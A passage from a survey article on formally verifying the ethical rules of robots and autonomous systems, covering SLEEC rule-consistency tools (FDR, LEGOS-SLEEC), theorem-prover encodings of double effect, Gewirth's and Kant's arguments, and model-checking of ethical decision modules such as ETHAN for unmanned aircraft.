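| 1 | 1 to 3 | none | after 1, up to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | none | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | after 4, up to 5 | 3 to 5 |

Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute. A conflict would then require *s* + 2 ≤ 1, which is impossible for an alarm that follows the fall. But the robot would then have to respect a refusal for only a minute, after which the rules neither require nor forbid a call.

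The repair works for the order of events that Calinescu and colleagues consider, but not for the reverse order. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at minute 0, giving the robot until minute 2 to call. At minute 1.5, before the robot has called, the person falls and refuses help. The new ban runs to minute 2.5, past the deadline. Under Feng and colleagues' definition this is still a situational conflict, and no shorter ban would remove it, because the person could always fall closer to the deadline. If the robot received reports of a person on the floor at minutes 0 and 1, the bans would also cover the whole window for responding to an alarm at minute 0, because each report starts its own ban.

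A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids the reverse-order conflict, but R2 does not require it to call immediately. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a runtime guardrail that lets a smoke alarm override a refusal, which would settle these cases, but their revised R3 does not include that priority. If the designers wrote it into the rule, for example with a measure that records an active alarm, the consistency check would cover it too.

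### A person who cannot answer

R3 also treats a missing answer as a refusal. An unconscious person cannot assent, so *humanAssents* is false and the robot must wait at least four minutes before calling. The rules allow an earlier call only if the person assented before passing out and the robot still reads the old answer. Calinescu and colleagues class this as over-restrictiveness, since helping such a person is part of the robot's purpose.

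The designers cannot even state that purpose properly in the original vocabulary. "Call when somebody is on the floor and does not assent" would include conscious people who refuse, and for them the ban is deliberate. Calinescu and colleagues therefore add a measure, *userResponsive*, and let the ban apply only if the person is responsive and does not assent. With the shorter ban included, the revised rule gives these results:

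| Person on the floor | *humanAssents* | *userResponsive* | Original R3 | Revised R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts help | true | true | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| Refuses help | false | true | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| Is unconscious | false | false | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

This repair requires the robot to ask "Are you okay?" and use its perception software to detect a response. If it misses a clear refusal, it may call against the person's wishes. If an injured person groans, the robot might count them as responsive even though they haven't assented, and the revised rule would then never require a call. A consistency check takes the value of *userResponsive* as given, so it cannot expose such errors.

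### Checking pairs of rules with FDR

Researchers have built two kinds of tool for these checks. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro, Burholt and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, SLEEC-TK, an environment for writing and checking rules. SLEEC-TK translates each rule into a small process and passes the processes to the model checker FDR.

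*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) explains how to translate rules into processes in tock-CSP, a notation for systems that interact through shared events, including a "tock" that marks each unit of time. A process first waits for the rule's trigger and reads any measures it needs, without letting time pass. It then enforces the response and returns to waiting. If each tock is one minute, a duty with a two-minute deadline allows at most two tocks before the required event, and a four-minute ban becomes a pause of four tocks.

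In one run of R2 and the original R3 together, the person falls and refuses, the alarm sounds at once, and two tocks pass. R2's process then allows no further tock until the robot calls, while R3's process allows no call until two more tocks have passed. The resulting deadlock is the conflict, and FDR returns the sequence of events that led to it as a counterexample.

The translation can change the result in edge cases. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a ban includes its last instant, so an alarm at exactly minute 2 conflicts with the four-minute ban. In the process version, the pause has just ended at minute 4, so the robot can still call in time. The process version also handles only one trigger of a rule at a time, so a second fall during the pause does not start a second countdown.

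According to Calinescu and colleagues, this method looks for conflicts and redundancies between pairs of rules. In the curtain example, comparing pairs would not reveal that the 30-minute rule is redundant, because it follows from the signalling rule and the 20-minute rule together but from neither alone. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose processes because the same translation can later be used to check a robot's design against the rules. They argue that first-order logic would support the consistency check but not the later model checking.

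### Checking the whole rule set with LEGOS

The other approach, which Feng and colleagues call N-Check, puts all the rules into one formula. Their tool for it, LEGOS-SLEEC, uses a version of first-order logic in which each occurrence of an event is an object with a time attached. The 30-minute curtain rule becomes the statement that for every request object at a time when the user is dressed, there is an opening object between 0 and 30 minutes later.

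An ordinary solver cannot try every possible number of objects. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking*, developed the search procedure, LEGOS, that gets round this. It starts with no objects and adds them only when the formula demands them. On the contradictory curtain rules it works roughly as follows:

1. The fact "exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed" demands a request, so the search adds one, say at minute 0.
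2. The 30-minute rule now applies to that request and demands an opening at some minute *b* between 0 and 30. The search adds it.
3. The 40-minute rule forbids any opening between minutes 0 and 40, which now includes *b*. No value of *b* satisfies both constraints.

The search stops here and returns "unsatisfiable". It involved only two events, but the result holds for histories of any length, because every history with the request would have to contain an opening that breaks the ban.

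At each stage, LEGOS checks two versions of the problem. The relaxed version allows new objects but applies the rules only to objects already added. If it has no solution, neither does the full problem. The strict version allows no new objects. A solution to it that satisfies every rule is a genuine history, which LEGOS can return as a counterexample. If only the relaxed version has a solution, LEGOS adds the missing objects and tries again.

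This procedure does not always finish, because the general problem is undecidable for the logic of time and data that Feng, Marsso and colleagues started from. Users can therefore set a bound on the number of events. If the search exceeds it, the answer is "bounded-unsatisfiable", which means that no example exists within the bound, though a larger one may exist. The bound does not limit how much time the events span, so two events ten years apart still count as two.

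A harmless routine can make the search run for ever. Suppose a robot must charge between 10 and 60 minutes after each patrol, and patrol between 10 and 60 minutes after each charge. The definition of compliance uses finite histories, and every finite history of this routine ends with a duty still to fulfil, so a search without a bound would keep adding events. The fault would lie in the use of finite histories, since the robot could follow this routine every day without breaking a rule.

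Detecting a situational conflict takes a further step, because the solver has to find a situation from which *every* continuation breaks a rule, and a search for one history cannot establish that directly. Feng and colleagues rely on the fact that every SLEEC time limit is an unbroken interval. Their test looks for a duty whose remaining time lies entirely within a ban that the robot cannot escape through an "otherwise" clause or by other means. Any conflict the test reports is real. In the ALMI case, comparing the end of the ban with the deadline for the call is enough.

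The converse does not hold. Feng and colleagues describe a pattern of four rules that their test misses, and one can translate it into meals and medicine:

- When the user reports pain, give medicine within 5 hours.
- When the user eats, give no medicine for 4 hours.
- When the user reports hunger, serve a meal within 3 hours.
- When the user reports pain, serve no meal for 1 hour.

The user ate an hour ago and now reports both pain and hunger. The last meal rules out medicine for another 3 hours, so the robot can give it only between hour 3 and the deadline at hour 5. The robot must also serve a meal after hour 1 and no later than hour 3. Whatever time it chooses, that meal rules out medicine until after hour 5, so the rules are already impossible to keep. The test does not detect this because no ban now in force lasts until the medicine deadline, and the ban that rules out the remaining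 time starts only with the next meal.

How much a "no conflict found" result proves depends on the check. LEGOS-SLEEC can prove that a rule set has no vacuous conflicts. For situational conflicts, the result means that no duty conflicts with a ban already in force, so conflicts that depend on a later, unavoidable event may remain. A clean result from FDR covers only the pairs it compared. All these checks test the rules as written, and a consistent set can still require something wrong.

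### From a proof to a diagnosis

A lawyer or carer cannot tell from "unsatisfiable" alone which words to change, so LEGOS also produces a proof. The proof is a list of steps, each with references to the earlier steps it depends on. *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (Feng, Marsso and Chechik, 2024) describes how to extract a diagnosis from this proof.

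Feng and colleagues give a small example with two rules: "when A then B within 10 minutes" and "when A and P then B within 20 minutes", where P is some complicated condition. To show that the 20-minute rule is redundant, the solver tries to break it while keeping the 10-minute rule:

1. Assume that A occurs at minute *a*, P holds, and B does not occur by minute *a* + 20.
2. By the 10-minute rule, B occurs at some minute *b* no later than *a* + 10.
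3. By the assumption, *b* must be later than *a* + 20. This contradicts step 2.

The tool then works backwards from the contradiction to the words that caused it. The contradiction depends on the trigger A, the response B and the two deadlines, so the tool highlights those words in the original rules. It leaves P unmarked because the contradiction does not depend on it. The author can see that the 20-minute rule would be redundant whatever P meant, so rewording P would not help.

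For a situational conflict, the tool first finds the situation, such as a fall after which help is refused, followed by a smoke alarm. It then adds those events to the formula as facts, proves that no permitted continuation exists, and highlights the clauses used in the proof. Insufficiency involves no contradiction to trace, so the tool shows a history in which the concern arises even though the robot follows every rule.

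### What the tools have found

In 2024 Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on the 233 rules of their nine case studies, which include a drone that looks for tree diseases, a system that monitors drivers' attention, and ALMI. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. All eight co-wrote the paper, though none had worked on the checking method. They reviewed their rules by hand, and then the tool analysed each system's rules in less than a minute.

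The paper's abstract reports 62 issues, but its results by type add up to 68:

| Fault | Genuine issues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The first two rows best support the finer definition of conflict. Careful readers had left only rules that could apply in some situation, but they had overlooked 20 situations in which the rules clashed. Each clash involved two or three rules and depended on the values of only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures. To notice a clash, a reader would have had to think of that exact combination.

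The people who wrote the rules also decided which issues were genuine, in sessions with the tool's developers. Logic mostly settles whether rules conflict, but insufficiency depends more on opinion. The stakeholders debated, for example, whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health. The study shows that the tool finds faults that remain after manual review. It had no control group, so it does not show how much better a team works with the tool than without it, and it did not measure how many faults the tool missed.

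When stakeholders repaired a fault, they added a rule in 60% of cases and refined an existing one in 23%, and they seldom deleted or merged rules. In the ALMI file in the University of Toronto's *Real-world Use Cases Normative Requirements Repository*, they resolved a situational conflict by adding an event, AskCallHelp. Such additions can create new conflicts, so the team has to rerun the checks after each repair.

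Later work has concentrated on making the results easier to use. The first version of LEGOS-SLEEC listed the value of every measure at every moment of a conflict. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) kept only the values of measures that appear in the conflicting rules, which cut the list for an ALMI conflict from 15 values to 3. They also added an editor that completes rules and catches misspelt names. In a trial, a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved a conflict faster with the new version. But each person used the two versions on different systems, and the editor's automatic completion also saved time, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the shorter diagnosis.

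For insufficiency, the new version lists the existing rules that mention the same events as the concern. This helped when there were three such rules, but with nine it was little better than reading the whole set.

A language model can also explain FDR's counterexamples. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* describes SLEEC-LLM, which gives a model the rules, their formal translation, the counterexample and a description of the robot. The model returns an explanation in plain English and two possible repairs. In a small study, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to resolve four planted faults. Both groups resolved all four with the model's help and two of four without it, though each group used the model on one system and repaired a different one by hand. Participants had some trouble with incorrect syntax.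 Users resubmit the edited rules to the same formal check, which may catch a wrong suggestion. The check can confirm that a conflict is gone, but not that the new rule still expresses what the experts wanted.

By 2026 the tools covered more of the process. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) covers collecting a dressing robot's rules, checking them for consistency, and then checking the robot's design. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) starts earlier, with a diagram of the system's goals and the values behind them. Software translates the diagram into SLEEC rules, and LEGOS-SLEEC checks them. When it finds a conflict, the designers can trace the rules back to the goals that produced them.

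Silva Junior and colleagues tested this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The tool found a conflict between two generated rules. The first requires the system to be tracking the patient outdoors within 300 seconds after outdoor tracking starts. The second forbids outdoor tracking when the patient's consent changes to partial tracking. The conflict reflects a real choice between continuous monitoring and the patient's wishes, which the researchers leave to the stakeholders to negotiate.

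The generated ban has no time limit. Getir Yaman and colleagues require a limit on every ban, because otherwise it would disable the event permanently. Feng and colleagues instead treat a missing limit as zero, so the rule forbids outdoor tracking only at the instant when the consent changes. A second later, the system may resume the monitoring that the patient has just refused.

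## Testing ethical theories with a proof assistant

The checks in the previous section take a rule set as given. A moral theory is an attempt to derive rules from something more basic, such as what it means to act for a purpose. Logicians have encoded several such theories in theorem provers to check whether the premises are consistent and whether the conclusions follow from them.

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed in 2005 using machine-checked proofs to make robots trustworthy. A proof in deontic logic would establish that an action is permissible, and an English translation of the proof would explain the action to people. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) lists four ways it improves on this and similar work: its logic handles contrary-to-duty obligations, it allows general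 statements about purposes as well as people, its formulas are easier to read, and users can work on a proof interactively alongside the automatic provers.

### The doctrine of double effect

Bringsjord's group later mechanized double effect, the principle that led Dennis and Fisher's smart home to rule out an evacuation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, have a program check four conditions:

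- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth condition is that the agent would rather not have to act. It requires reasoning about what the agent would want if things were different, which is hard to automate, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it for later.

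They tried the program on two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which would stop it. The program approved the switch and rejected the push. The two cases differed only on the fourth condition.

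To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In the switch case, if it deletes everything about the third person, the trolley still changes track and the two people live, so the death was a side effect. In the push case, the deletion removes the obstacle and the two people die, so the death was a means.

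Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this definition is imperfect, for instance when the two events involve the same object. Their printed formula also has a slip. Read literally, it keeps the statements that they say should be deleted. The test would also still treat the smart home's lights as a bad means to a good end, because it counts any effect with a negative value as bad, however small.

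The verdicts also depend on the researchers' premise that the agent ought to save the two people. The program derives the agent's intention from that duty, but a real machine's intention would have to come from somewhere else. Suppose two self-driving cars each hit a dog to avoid a person, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. They behave the same way, but only the car without that motive complies with the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify compliance without access to a system's intentions. If a black box reports its own intentions, the verifier has to trust that the report is truthful.

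*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) mentions that researchers have also modelled weakness of will and virtue ethics in the same logic.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive human rights from the bare fact that people act for purposes. His Principle of Generic Consistency holds that every agent must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The argument runs roughly as follows:

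1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, as I see it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them.
6. The same is true of every agent who acts for purposes.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded this argument in Isabelle/HOL, using Carmo and Jones's logic with added quantifiers. They also added contexts, an idea from the philosopher David Kaplan, so that "I" can refer to a different agent each time. They defined a right through the duties of others, where Oᵢ is ideal obligation:

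RightTo *a* φ = Oᵢ(∀*b* ¬InterferesWith *b* (φ *a*))

In words, *a* has a right to something if nobody ought to interfere with *a*'s having it.

The hard part is getting from necessary goods to a right. To make that step valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth's argument left implicit:

- **Goodness:** if something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
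- **Ought implies ought to can:** if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. The logic already implies the familiar "ought implies can", but the proof needs this variant, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller consider closer to Gewirth's text.
- **Interference:** somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is impossible in every situation that is actually open.

The proof then succeeds. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so I ought to have them. They ought therefore to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere with them, which is what having a right to them means. Isabelle checks the whole argument in under a second.

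With the premises written out, a critic can see exactly what to reject. The goodness premise is the most doubtful. It turns something that is good from my point of view into something that ought to be the case, and the operator O does not record whose point of view the "ought" belongs to. Other people's duties then follow easily, but a sceptic about Gewirth would dispute that step. The interference premise works in both directions, so it oddly implies that if an earthquake makes well-being impossible for someone, some individual is interfering with them.

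The formalization also clarified how strong the conclusion is. Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending the argument, describes Gewirth as claiming the same certainty for the principle as for the law of non-contradiction. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller verified the principle in a weaker sense, which Kaplan called indexical validity. A sentence is indexically valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it, as "I am here now" is, even though the speaker could have been elsewhere.

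Finally, Nitpick found a model of all the axioms with one individual and two worlds, which proves that the axioms are consistent. Because the model contains only one person, it does not show what the theory requires when two people's freedoms conflict. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they wanted to test the argument's validity, not to defend Gewirth.

### Kant's universal law

Under Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law, people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) formalized the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading, on which a principle fails if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone acted on it. For example, if everyone who needed cash falsely promised to repay a loan, lenders would stop lending, and the false promise would no longer bring in money.

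Kant called such a principle a maxim. Singh represents it as a triple (*C*, *A*, *G*) of circumstance, act and goal: "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money." The other definitions build on this:

- A person wills the maxim if, in every world where *C* holds, that person does *A*.
- The maxim is effective for a person if *G* comes about exactly when that person wills it.
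- It is not universalizable if everyone's willing it would make it ineffective.
- The formula of universal law prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable.

Singh first used Nitpick to check whether this formula already followed from Carmo and Jones's logic. Nitpick found a counterexample with one person and one world, in which the formula would prohibit a maxim that the logic alone does not, so the formula adds to the logic. Singh then made it an axiom, and Nitpick found a model of the enlarged logic with two people and one world, which shows that the addition is consistent. The formula is restricted to well-formed maxims because Singh found that it causes a contradiction if it also covers maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

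### Lies and jokes

Critics of Kant object that a ban on lying would also ban jokes. Korsgaard replies that a lie works only if somebody believes it, whereas a joke does not need to deceive anyone. Singh set out to reproduce this answer with two factual premises. The first is a definition, under which the goal of a lie requires that somebody believe a falsehood and the goal of a joke does not. The second is that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it.

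On paper, these premises are enough to reach the verdict. If everyone wills the lie, everyone utters the falsehood, so nobody believes it and the liar fails to achieve the goal. The maxim is ineffective when universalized, so the formula prohibits it. A joke can still amuse people when nobody believes it, so this argument does not prohibit joking.

The proof that Singh prints does not use either premise. Isabelle proofs name the assumptions they draw on, and this one draws only on three technical ones: that the maxim has three parts, that it is well-formed, and that its circumstances hold. The reason lies in the definition of "well-formed", which requires the following to be true in every world:

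¬(*C* → *G*) ∧ ¬(*C* → *A*(*s*))

Singh wanted to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal. That requires only *some* world where the circumstances hold without the act, and some world where they hold without the goal. But ¬(*C* → *G*) is true only where *C* is true and *G* is false, so if it must be true in every world, the agent never reaches the goal. By the same reasoning, the agent never performs the act, and therefore never wills the maxim. "If everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is then vacuously true, because its condition is never met. As printed, the formula prohibits every well-formed maxim.

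Singh's proof that joking is permissible starts from the same three technical assumptions that, by the lying proof, make the joke prohibited. Both results can hold only if the assumptions about joking contradict each other, and anything follows from contradictory assumptions. The joking proof doesn't use the trust premise either. Singh also proves that lying to a murderer who asks for his victim is permissible, and notes beside the proof that it doesn't use its common-sense assumptions.

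Singh had written eight tests of faithfulness to Kant's ethics, and the formalization passed all of them. An earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the base logic passed none. But none of the eight tests checks whether an innocent maxim comes out as permissible, so a formula that prohibits too much can pass. Moving the negation in the definition might repair the formula, but Nitpick's consistency result applies only to the version it checked.

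Singh acknowledges another difficulty, known as the tailoring objection. Someone could add "when my name is John Doe" to a maxim about lying. The maxim would then apply to so few people that universalizing it would do no harm, and it would pass. To exclude such cases, someone has to decide which circumstances are morally relevant, and Singh leaves that to future work.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, avoids tailoring by leaving circumstances out, so that a maxim contains only an act and a purpose. Olson's proofs are written out by hand and list the background facts they need. In one, Karli considers making Jan a false promise to repay money for a trip. The proof assumes three facts:

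- Somebody else also wants travel money.
- A promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, at least one person makes one, so lenders believe no promises and Karli's plan cannot work. But by acting on her maxim, she assumes the plan will work. Olson concludes from this contradiction that the maxim is impermissible.

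The assumption about lenders is far stronger than the argument needs. Under it, a single false promise by anyone destroys all trust. Karli's own promise to Jan is false, so her plan contradicts itself even if nobody copies her, and the verdict does not depend on the universal law. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional failures and hopes to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". He also points out that how an act is described can change the result. The logic prohibits murdering a rival for a job, but it might permit the same act if it is described as "destroys a collection of cells".

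### The objection from formalization choices

These cases support the general objection that whoever formalizes a theory decides the result by choosing the definitions, background facts and logic. In *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) isolated the effect of the logic by changing it while keeping the moral claims the same, as in the data protection example.

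Their example is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, which compares three populations. In A, everyone has a very good life. A+ contains the same people plus others whose lives are less good but still worth living. B is as large as A+, and everyone in it has the same quality of life, which is slightly higher than the average in A+ but lower than in A. Three judgements seem plausible: A is better than B, A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+. But the last two suggest that B is better than A.

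Whether Isabelle's tools found the judgements consistent depended on two technical choices. The first was which properties to require of the ranking of possible worlds. The second was whether to define a "best" world as one that is at least as good as every other, or only as one that no other world is strictly better than.

| Ranking of worlds | Best = at least as good as every rival | Best = no rival is strictly better |
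|---|---|---|
| "At least as good as" is transitive | Inconsistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
| Only "strictly better than" must be transitive | Consistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
| "Strictly better than" never runs in a circle | Consistent | Consistent |

Some philosophers had proposed escaping the paradox by giving up transitivity altogether. The results indicate that weakening it can be enough, although the interval order, another weakening that Parent and Benzmüller tried, did not help under either definition of "best". They could also keep full transitivity by allowing endless sequences of better and better worlds, but with that definition of "best", a conflict of duties can make everything obligatory.

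Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, accept that such choices are unavoidable and argue that they should be visible and easy to revise. They compare these choices to the convention in some mathematical libraries that 1/0 = 0, which simplifies many proofs but which later users may mistake for a mathematical truth. They would rather treat the logic as a replaceable part of the design, as in LogiKEy. They acknowledge that most proofs that the embedded logics behave as intended exist only on paper. Machine-checked versions so far cover propositional and first-order modal logic.

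Singh's formalization shows both the value and the limits of this reply. Because Isabelle proofs list their assumptions, a reader can discover that the proof about lying doesn't need the trust premise. But Singh's caption says the proof relies on that premise, so this was easy to miss even with the assumptions listed. A useful routine check would be to delete each moral or factual premise in turn and see whether the proof still succeeds.

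### Letting a language model supply the premises

Recent work partly automates the search for hidden premises. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had a language model translate short arguments into logic and passed the translations to Isabelle. If the proof failed, the model revised the explanation and tried again, up to three times. They tested 103 arguments, many from bioethics, in four logics, including Carmo and Jones's. The best combination, GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, produced a valid argument in about 78% of cases. First-order logic did better on everyday reasoning.

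In one case, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The argument's conclusion is that the doctor ought to treat, because the refusal does not express an autonomous choice. Isabelle could not derive this at first, and the model supplied a different missing premise for each logic. With first-order logic, it added that the reason for respecting a refusal does not apply to patients who lack mental competence. With Carmo and Jones's logic, it added that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. With standard deontic logic, it added that one ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment has been undercut.

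The premise added under standard deontic logic nearly restates the conclusion. Farjami and colleagues did not evaluate whether people would find the added premises natural, so the success rate measures how often the system made an argument valid, including cases where the added premise assumes most of the conclusion.

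## Proving that a decision module follows its rules

A program that applies a set of rules may contain mistakes, whether the rules come from a group of stakeholders or from a moral theory. If some available action breaks no rule, the module obeys by choosing such an action. In emergencies, there is often no such action. For example, an aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway may have to risk hitting either the runway lights or a person. Designers then have to rank violations, and proving obedience means proving that the module never chooses an action when a better-ranked one is available.

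### Ranking actions that all break a rule

Formal Raising, the design by Drechsler and Plump, compares two actions by how many violations each has at the highest priority level where the totals differ. This comparison ranks lying to an attacker above revealing where somebody is, even though no rule makes an exception for lies that save a life. Whether the module chooses the lie depends on which actions the planner proposes. A refusal to answer that endangered nobody would violate neither protection of life nor truthfulness, so it would rank above the lie.

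A person, a further property or some non-ethical criterion can break a tie that the program reports. Each property is either violated or not, so an action that endangers one person ties with an action that endangers a hundred, unless the designers add a property that distinguishes them.

Hard properties take precedence over all priority levels. In Drechsler and Plump's code, non-discrimination is hard and protection of life is not, although life has the highest priority number. In their example, the alternative to discriminating is a minor inconvenience, so the result is easy to accept. But the code would also choose a non-discriminatory action that endangers a life over a discriminatory one that saves it. If the designers made protection of life hard too, both actions would violate a hard property, and the program would fall back on the priority levels, where life comes first.

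The ranking works like alphabetical order, so if *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* beats *c*. A program can therefore safely find the best action by comparing pairs. Drechsler and Plump illustrate their C program with examples but do not prove that it implements the ranking. Others have proved such properties for similar rankings, mostly in programs whose reasoning is easier to inspect.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

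Many of these programs are BDI agents, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is an entry in a database, such as "the brakes have failed", and it may be false. A desire is a long-term aim, and an intention is an aim the agent is now pursuing. The programmer writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. For example, a plan with the single step "turn left" might apply when the agent has the goal of completing its mission and believes that the brakes have failed. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose condition is true, and carries out a step.

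A model checker can explore such an agent because each choice depends on a limited number of explicit beliefs. The verifier replaces the sensors with an artificial environment that can supply any combination of beliefs. The checker runs the agent until the agent finishes or reaches a state already examined. It then returns to the last point where information arrived, supplies different information, and continues until it has tried every combination. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the tool used for most of the proofs below, does this by running the agent's own program.

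Numerical scores make verification much harder. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues point out in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019) that arbitrary numbers tend to make the search infinite or at least very large. They therefore replaced the weighted sum in an earlier robot with a series of comparisons.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) presents a theorem that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary agent and a non-trivial set of rules, whether the agent always chooses a permissible action. The theorem does not apply to a module with finitely many states and inputs, because a search through all of them must end, although it may take too long to be useful.

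### ETHAN and the unmanned aircraft

ETHAN is a BDI language for agents that control unmanned aircraft. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a paper from a 2013 conference, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assume that the aircraft's normal plans are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air. If those plans run out or fail, the agent asks an external planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

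An ethical policy gives each concern a rank for the current phase of flight, and a higher rank means a worse violation. ETHAN compares plans by their worst violations first and uses lower ranks to break ties, much as Formal Raising does. Dennis and colleagues developed three scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot:

| Emergency | Options, with the ranks of the concerns they violate | ETHAN's choice |
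|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Left, towards runway lights (2, 1); right, towards a worker (3, 1); straight on, towards a manned aircraft (4) | Left |
| Another aircraft keeps approaching after the required right turn | Turn left (2); make an emergency landing (4, 3, 2); return to base (4) | Turn left, then return to base if that fails |
| Fuel runs low | Field with power lines (4, 3, 2, 1); field with people (5, 2); empty road (4, 2) | Empty road |

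In the fuel scenario, the road and the field with power lines both risk damage to critical infrastructure, at rank 4. The field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, at rank 3, so the module chooses the road.

The proofs concern the approaching aircraft, which could appear or disappear at any moment, so that each plan might succeed or fail. The four concerns are breaking the turn-right rule (rank 2), breaking the 500-foot rule (rank 2), hitting something on the ground (rank 3) and hitting an aircraft (rank 4). Dennis and colleagues proved one formula for each. With G for "at every moment" and B for "the agent believes", the formula for hitting something on the ground is:

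G(B *concern*(ground) → B *others_violate*(ground, aircraft))

The formula means that whenever ETHAN believes its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every untried plan risks either that or a collision with an aircraft. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per formula. To express the formulas, the researchers had to give the agent extra beliefs that served only the proof. They call this undesirable because the extra beliefs could affect what the agent does.

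Dennis and colleagues conclude that the agent acts unethically only if its remaining options are even less ethical, but the four formulas prove something weaker. Suppose turning left has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. The landing is worse because it risks two further violations. But returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft, and that concern is on the list in all four formulas, so all four would still be true. They mention that similar formulas can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

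Such proofs also take the ranks as given. The code printed for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. An agent that applied those ranks correctly would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it follows its policy would still succeed.

To catch this kind of mistake, Dennis and Fisher recommend a second set of properties, which state the right answer in particular scenarios. They describe an aircraft making an emergency landing under a policy that ranks harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The model checker tried every combination of four landing sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. For the smart home that would not evacuate, the property was that it always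 evacuates in a fire, day or night. These checks can find a wrong ranking only in scenarios that somebody has thought of and where people agree on the answer.

### The human and the hole

ETHAN relies on its planner to label the consequences of each plan. The consequence engine that Alan Winfield's group built in 2014 predicts consequences by simulation. In the group's experiments, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target while other robots, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. The robot normally avoided collisions, but it could move into a human's path to divert them. In an outline of the engine's logic, an outcome scores 0 if the human or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

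Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine in a form that AJPF could check. It works in four steps:

1. Simulate each available action and record what happens to the humans and the robot.
2. Add up the harm to humans and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
3. Among those, keep only the actions with the least harm to the robot.
4. Pass these to the ordinary controller, which picks the one that brings the robot closest to its target.

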